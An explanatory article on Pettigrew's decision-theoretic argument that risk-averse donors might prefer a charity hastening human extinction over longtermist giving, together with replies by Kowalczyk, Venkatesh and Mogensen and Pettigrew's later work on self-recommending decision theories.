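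Under Pettigrew's amended principle, you must combine the attitudes of everyone your choice might affect, giving extra weight to the more risk-averse. The principle applies only where someone might be harmed, so you may take a risk when choosing a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend if the worst possible outcome is a merely good trip. In the extinction case, who exists depends on what happens, so you must first combine the attitudes within each possible population and then combine the results, again favouring caution. Since studies suggest that most people are risk-averse, Pettigrew thinks the combined attitude may well be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

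Pettigrew leaves open how to combine people's attitudes to risk but suggests, as an illustration, taking a weighted average of their risk functions. By our own calculation, this makes the result very sensitive to small changes in the weights. If almost everyone has R(x) = x^1.5 and the rest are risk-neutral, the Happy Future Fund wins even when the risk-neutral people receive just 1% of the total weight. Their share would preserve at least 1% of the happy future's original weight in the average, which is three times what x^1.5 alone would leave. To reach his stronger conclusion this way, Pettigrew would have to give almost no weight to anyone who isn't risk-averse.

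In the January draft, Pettigrew considers a related worry, that people in a long happy future might evolve to be less cautious. He replies that these people would be lucky, and that those who would suffer in the miserable future have more to complain about, so their caution should count for more.

He also considers whether using risk-averse attitudes in morality could lead us to override what everyone affected wants. In the working paper's example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse. The first option gives Ann a utility of 12 or −8, depending on a coin toss, and gives Bob 0. The second gives Bob the coin toss and Ann a certain 1. Both prefer the first option, but total utility is one unit higher under the second whichever way the coin lands. Pettigrew points out that any plausible decision theory applied to total utility, including expected utility theory, would rank the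 second higher, so the problem isn't specific to his proposal.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pettigrew accepted that someone with a utilitarian axiology could consistently reject the second step and feel no obligation to consider other people's attitudes to risk. He thought this view was mistaken but did not know how to settle the question.

### Changing the assumptions

Pettigrew spends much of the paper testing whether the result holds with different numbers. In one test, he considers that art, science and philosophy might make the long happy future better than its pleasures alone do, without making the miserable one worse. He finds that the Quiet End Foundation still ranks first unless such goods multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5 when k = 1.5, or about 8.5 when k = 1.6. (We calculate slightly higher limits, of about 2.9 and 9.) He rejects the suggestion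 that human existence is good whatever people do with it. He thinks we value it for what people might achieve, and in the miserable future they never achieve it.

Counting other minds doesn't help the longtermist's case either. If animals and future artificial intelligences matter morally, the good future contains more happiness, but the bad one also contains more suffering. Pettigrew adds that people might keep neglecting the suffering of non-humans, so that artificial minds would live as miserably as factory-farmed animals do now. If few such minds would exist before a near-term extinction, counting them adds happiness or suffering only to the longer futures, which increases the Quiet End Foundation's advantage.

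The result also holds for other probabilities of extinction. Pettigrew starts with 1%, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the probability at one in six for the coming century. For k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation ranks above the Happy Future Fund whatever the starting probability, and also when a gift changes that probability by much more or much less than Pettigrew assumes.

The result is weaker when some of the money goes towards improving the future instead of just securing it. Pettigrew assumes that both charities could spend money this way, and uses a number n to measure how strongly this spending favours the better futures over the miserable one. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice as n rises. With k = 1.7 this doesn't happen until n is nearly 5, and with k = 2 the Quiet End Foundation is still the better choice at n = 9. The argument doesn't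 count against a gift that makes misery less likely and happiness more likely without changing the risk of extinction. Such a gift is an improvement whatever the donor's attitude to risk, so longtermists could accept Pettigrew's reasoning and give their money in that way.

These tests leave out the probability of the long miserable future. A reader of *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, the forum version of the paper, asked about it. Pettigrew replied that the result was "reasonably sensitive" to this number, but that greater risk aversion would make extinction the better option at lower probabilities. By our calculation, this works only over a small range. With k = 1.5, the result fails once the probability falls from one in 10 million to below about one in 24 million. For the result to hold at one in 100 million, k must be nearly 2. At one in a billion, k must be over 200, because the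 middling future is then worth far more than the misery avoided.

This also limits a reply that Pettigrew added to the published version. Some philosophers think we should represent our uncertainty about the far future with a range of probabilities instead of exact ones. He answers that the Quiet End Foundation comes out ahead across a wide range, so every probability in the range gives the same result. This would not hold if the range included a one-in-a-billion chance of the long miserable future, and it is hard to see what evidence could rule that out.

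Buchak's theory doesn't by itself favour extinction. Pettigrew's January draft notes that in a 2019 lecture, Buchak used the theory to argue that preventing extinction should come before improving the health of people alive today. She put present health ahead of raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. A cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether extinction is one of them. In Pettigrew's model, the long miserable future is far worse than extinction.

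### Pettigrew's conclusion

Pettigrew wrote on the forum that the paper was his attempt to deal with a tension between his philanthropic commitments and his views about risk. In the January draft he had not found a mistake in the argument but still hoped there was one. He thought changing the axiology to avoid the conclusion would be somewhat ad hoc. He also doubted that giving up consequentialism would help, because Greaves and MacAskill argue that most moral theories let stakes this large override other considerations. If they are right, the same stakes might override people's rights against a policy of hastening extinction.

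In the published version he writes that both conclusions seem wrong to him, but that he can't identify where the argument fails. He suggests, without confidence, that it may be a reductio ad absurdum of the consequentialism behind longtermism. He hopes readers will think more carefully about the place of risk in moral decisions, but he does not want them to redirect their giving or reject longtermism because of the paper.

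## Replies to the argument, and Pettigrew's later work on decision theory

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply published in the same issue of *The Monist* as Pettigrew's paper, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) deny that donors must consider other people's attitudes to risk, and argue that even a cautious donor has better options than hastening extinction. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to the way Pettigrew combines people's attitudes. Pettigrew himself has also raised an objection to risk-sensitive decision theories, including Buchak's, which his extinction argument relies on.

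### Whose caution should count

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh first question the principle Pettigrew uses to extend his argument to everyone, that you should combine the risk attitudes of the people you might harm. For Buchak, someone's attitude to risk is a judgement about how to pursue their goals. If that attitude isn't part of what is good for them, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason for anyone but their elected representative or legal proxy to follow it.

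Suppose instead that people's attitudes to risk do reflect their interests. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this creates a problem in a choice between two policies. Under one policy, Ann gets a small benefit for certain and Bob has a 1% chance of a large benefit. Under the other, Ann has a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, while Bob has a 2% chance of the small benefit. Buchak's theory allows both to prefer the first policy. But under either policy there is a 1% chance that one person gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. An impartial policymaker would therefore have no reason to prefer the policy that both people want.

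Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that cautious people deserve extra weight. Pettigrew supported the extra weight with the case of the roped climbers, but they think the leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. Their explanation also covers cases that are awkward for Pettigrew. A surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how risk-averse the patient is. You may also give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew's principle allows the raffle ticket only because he limits it to choices that might cause harm.

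Consent explains the climbing case more simply, but it isn't clear that this helps longtermists. People in a long miserable future would suffer enormous harm, and none of them could have consented to it, so a duty to avoid such harm might also count against securing a long future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that such a duty explains people's intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does, not that the duty exists.

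### People who might never exist

A further difficulty is that our choices can affect which attitudes to risk future people have. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your stable thirties. Having the earlier child is a gamble, because that child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life. The earlier child would also grow up risk-averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfied life, and would grow up to like risk. Judged by the attitudes of the child you have, either choice is wrong, because the earlier child would disapprove of the gamble and the later child would have preferred it.

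Kowalczyk and Venkatesh compare this with the novelist's dilemma in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. A standard answer, which they take from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, is to judge each life by the desires the novelist would have while living it. Similarly, you could judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child you would have. But suppose your child will have an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life wherever you live. A child raised in the city will like risk, and one raised in the suburbs, which are slightly more pleasant, will dislike it. The gamble looks better to someone who likes risk, so under this rule you would have to choose the city, even though the child's life there would be slightly worse whether it was happy or unhappy.

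Pettigrew's method avoids these reversals by combining the attitudes of all the possible populations into one. In the first example, you would probably wait, because the cautious child's attitude gets extra weight. The drawback is that you defer to someone who will then never exist. This would matter less if every possible population were cautious enough to reach the same verdict, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this is unlikely.

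### Mogensen on combining attitudes

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing for a group, which Pettigrew illustrates with an example in his reply. You can give Asa and Bea 2 units of utility each, or take a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other, with an even chance of either result. If both have the risk function R(x) = x², each values the gamble at 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 and would rather have the 2. Adding up these individual valuations favours the safe option by 4 to 2.5. Applying their shared risk attitude to the total utility favours the gamble, because it is certain to produce 5 units and the safe option produces only 4.

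Pettigrew applies the combined attitude to totals. Mogensen argues that this doesn't fit the reason for considering people's attitudes, which is that we should be able to justify our choices to the people they affect. It is hard to see how overriding what both Asa and Bea want for themselves respects them. In Mogensen's example, the total is the same whichever option you take, so Pettigrew's method permits the option neither person wants, even though nothing is gained by it.

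In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replied that you must primarily justify to Asa and Bea your attitude to risk, not the choice you make with it. Utilitarians value the total, but utilitarianism doesn't settle which attitude to use when you are uncertain. Mogensen answers that if only good outcomes matter morally, you don't owe anyone a justification for your attitude. If you do owe one, it must be because you should respect people for some other reason, and respecting them would surely include caring about what they want. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for an argument addressed to utilitarians.

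Pettigrew can't easily switch to adding up individual valuations, because those valuations stop making sense when it is uncertain who will exist. What a gamble is worth to Afryea depends on her utility in every outcome, and she has none in outcomes where she doesn't exist. Mogensen rejects counting it as zero, because he thinks non-existent people have no level of welfare at all. If Pettigrew considered only people who are certain to exist, respect for attitudes to risk would have little bearing on the far future.

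A more promising method is to value each person's prospects within each possible population, add up these values, and apply the risk function to the results. Mogensen tests it with two options, G and H, which differ only in whether Csaba exists in the third outcome. The three outcomes are equally likely, and everyone has the risk function R(x) = x².

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba under G | Csaba under H |
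|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | doesn't exist | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | doesn't exist | 1 |

Under G, each outcome has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, so G is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. Under H, outcomes 2 and 3 have the same population, so you first value each person's prospects across the two. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, which is worth 0.25. The sum is 5.25, so H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.56. H scores lower than G, although it only adds a person with a life worth living. Mogensen knows of no method that avoids such results and also respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed.

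### Other ways to avoid a miserable future

Even a donor who should be risk-averse need not favour extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that such a donor could work directly on the threats that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. For the same reduction in the probability of misery, direct work is better than hastening extinction, and it also helps people alive today. It would not be the better choice if it reduced that probability much less than hastening extinction did.

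They also argue that trying to hasten extinction could make misery more likely. The Quiet End Foundation works peacefully, but a voluntary end to humanity would need everyone to take part, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect that. Violent or destructive attempts could leave survivors in a worse world. Small side effects of this kind could overturn Pettigrew's result. With R(x) = x^1.5, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the long miserable future by about one in a trillion. By our calculation, if side effects cancelled 60% of this reduction, the gift would be no better than leaving things as they are.

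Buchak used her theory to favour preventing extinction in her 2019 lecture, the first Parfit Memorial Lecture. According to the transcript by the Global Priorities Institute (2019), she compared three programmes with the same expected utility. A health programme adds 2 units to every possible future, "existential insurance" makes a catastrophe worth −200 slightly less likely, and an "existential lottery ticket" makes a wonderful future, such as one where we settle other galaxies, slightly more likely. A risk-averse donor would rank the insurance first, the health programme second and the lottery ticket last, though a much higher expected utility could still move a programme up the ranking. Buchak counted human extinction among the catastrophes to insure against, whereas in Pettigrew's model the Quiet End Foundation provides insurance against the long miserable future.

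Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add an example that raises doubts about the theory itself. In it, civilisation on another planet has a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100 and a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth 100, while an empty planet is worth 0. With R(x) = x², the gamble is worth 0.51 × (−100) + 0.49 × 100 = −2, so you would rather the planet were empty. Humanity is going to end itself on Earth for the same reason, but it could first wait to see whether it can develop the technology to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there, which has an even chance of working. Ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so the theory favours ending now.

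Waiting halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia, but it cuts the weight of utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12 and that of dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28. So a chance to prevent a gamble you consider unacceptable makes your prospects worse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to reject Buchak's theory.

Most of these objections don't undermine Pettigrew's argument about individual risk-averse donors. If you follow Buchak's theory, accept the utilitarian axiology and can choose only between his two charities and doing nothing, the calculations still favour the Quiet End Foundation. The objections are much stronger against his extension of the argument to everyone. One response to *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise accepted the conclusion about risk-averse donors and rejected the extension. But even the argument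 about individuals assumes that it is rational to follow Buchak's theory.

### Choosing how to choose

Pettigrew raised an objection to Buchak's theory in a blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022), and developed it in *On choosing how to choose* (2023). The full version is *Choosing How to Choose* by Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025). A decision theory is self-recommending if, when you use it to choose which decision theory to follow, you may choose that same theory, and self-undermining if you may not.

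To make this precise, Pettigrew and colleagues consider picking strategies, plans that specify which option to take in every decision you might face. A strategy's value is the utility of the options you would take by following it. You don't yet know which decision you will face, so choosing a strategy is itself a choice under uncertainty.

Suppose you might have to choose between £1 million for certain and a risky investment with a 10/11 chance of £5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Suppose also that £1 million is worth 100 units of utility to you, £5 million is worth 200, and R(x) = x². If you face this choice, the investment is worth (10/11)² × 200, or about 165, so you take it. Now suppose you are leaving instructions for your stockbroker, with an 11% chance that the choice will come up. If it doesn't, you get £1 million. Telling the broker to take the certain £1 million is worth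 100. Telling the broker to invest gives you a 1% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, which is worth 0.99² × 100 + 0.1² × 100, or about 99. So you tell the broker to take the £1 million, the opposite of what you would do if you faced the choice yourself, even though you expect no change in your values or your evidence about the investment.

Pettigrew and colleagues prove that this can't happen under expected utility theory. However uncertain you are about which decisions you will face, following the theory with your own credences has the highest expected utility, and any strategy with some chance of departing from it does worse. They assume that your choices don't affect which state the world is in, that there are finitely many possible states, and that utilities have upper and lower limits. At first they also assume that learning which decision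 you face gives you no information about the world, but they show that the result holds without this assumption if you update by conditionalization.

Buchak's theory fails because it violates the Independence Principle. Under this principle, if you prefer one option to another, you should also prefer a chance of the first to an equal chance of the second, provided the rest of the gamble is the same. Any theory that violates the principle is self-undermining for at least some ways of being uncertain about your future decisions.

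Pettigrew made this the subject of his fourth John Locke Lecture. The abstract in *John Locke Lectures* (Oxford Faculty of Philosophy, 2025) describes an objection to every theory except expected utility theory, but his handout, *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), makes a weaker claim. It lists Buchak's theory as only "sometimes" self-undermining, and lists Maximin and the generalised Hurwicz criterion, which Pettigrew used in his own work on credences, as sometimes self-recommending.

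Defenders of risk-sensitive theories could reply that nobody is likely to face the exact odds in the stockbroker case. This is probably their best answer, since Pettigrew and colleagues admit they have no general result for realistic kinds of uncertainty. But Pettigrew and colleagues did find suggestive cases when they tested Buchak's theory on choices between two options whose utilities are uncertain, using many credences and risk functions of the form x^k, with k from 0.5 to 2. In every case except k = 1, which is expected utility theory, a different strategy did better by the theory's own standards.

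The lecture handout has a simpler example, a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins, where every price for the bet is equally likely. If your credence that she will win is 1/3 and R(x) = x², you would pay up to £1.11 for the bet. But before learning the price, you would rather commit to refusing the bet whatever the price turned out to be. This last result is our own calculation, which treats pounds as utility and assumes prices run from £0 to £10.

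Another reply is that theories like Buchak's apply only to ordinary choices, not to choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that defenders of these theories present them as general, and that choosing instructions for a stockbroker has the same form as choosing an ordinary gamble. A defender could also change how credences respond to learning which decision you face, but this means giving up conditionalization. Or you could be resolute, using the theory once to choose a strategy and then sticking to it even when you would later prefer something else.

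Passing the test also doesn't show that a theory is correct, since a theory on which every option is permissible would pass too. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak also replied to Pettigrew and Briggs, defending risk-averse people against earlier arguments that only those who maximise expected utility are rational. Pettigrew's own writings are in tension with each other. In February 2023 he argued that being self-undermining counts against a theory, but in his reply to Mogensen that June he agreed with Buchak that rationality permits many attitudes to risk.

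### What this means for the extinction argument

We infer that if the objection succeeds, the extinction argument loses a premise, because expected utility theory favours the Happy Future Fund by a wide margin. The problem also appears in the examples. In the two-planet case, before you know whether the technology will work, you would rather commit to leaving the other planet alone (−2) than to emptying it if you can (−15.5). But if the technology then worked, you would empty it.

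The same can happen with Pettigrew's charities. A donor with R(x) = x^1.5 would give to the Quiet End Foundation if she had to choose today. But she might think there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the choice will never arise because a long happy future will already be certain. By our own calculation, she would then want to commit in advance to giving to the Happy Future Fund if the choice did arise. This is because her risk function discounts the first small chance of the best outcome very heavily and any further chance less.

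This case is as artificial as the stockbroker's, and a defender could dismiss it for the same reason. But it shows that a donor who favours extinction when she makes the choice can still have good reason, by her own standards, to bind herself against it beforehand.

### The last two Locke Lectures

Pettigrew ended the series with moral philosophy. The fifth lecture was about consent, which usually makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong. Coerced consent doesn't have this effect. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an article on the same theme, Pettigrew considers whether consent can also fail when unjust social pressures have shaped the preferences behind it. In the sixth lecture he asked why you may place a heavy burden on your future self for your own benefit when you may not do this to another person. According to his summary in Oxford Philosophy (2026), his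 answer draws on a style of argument often used to defend minimal property rights.
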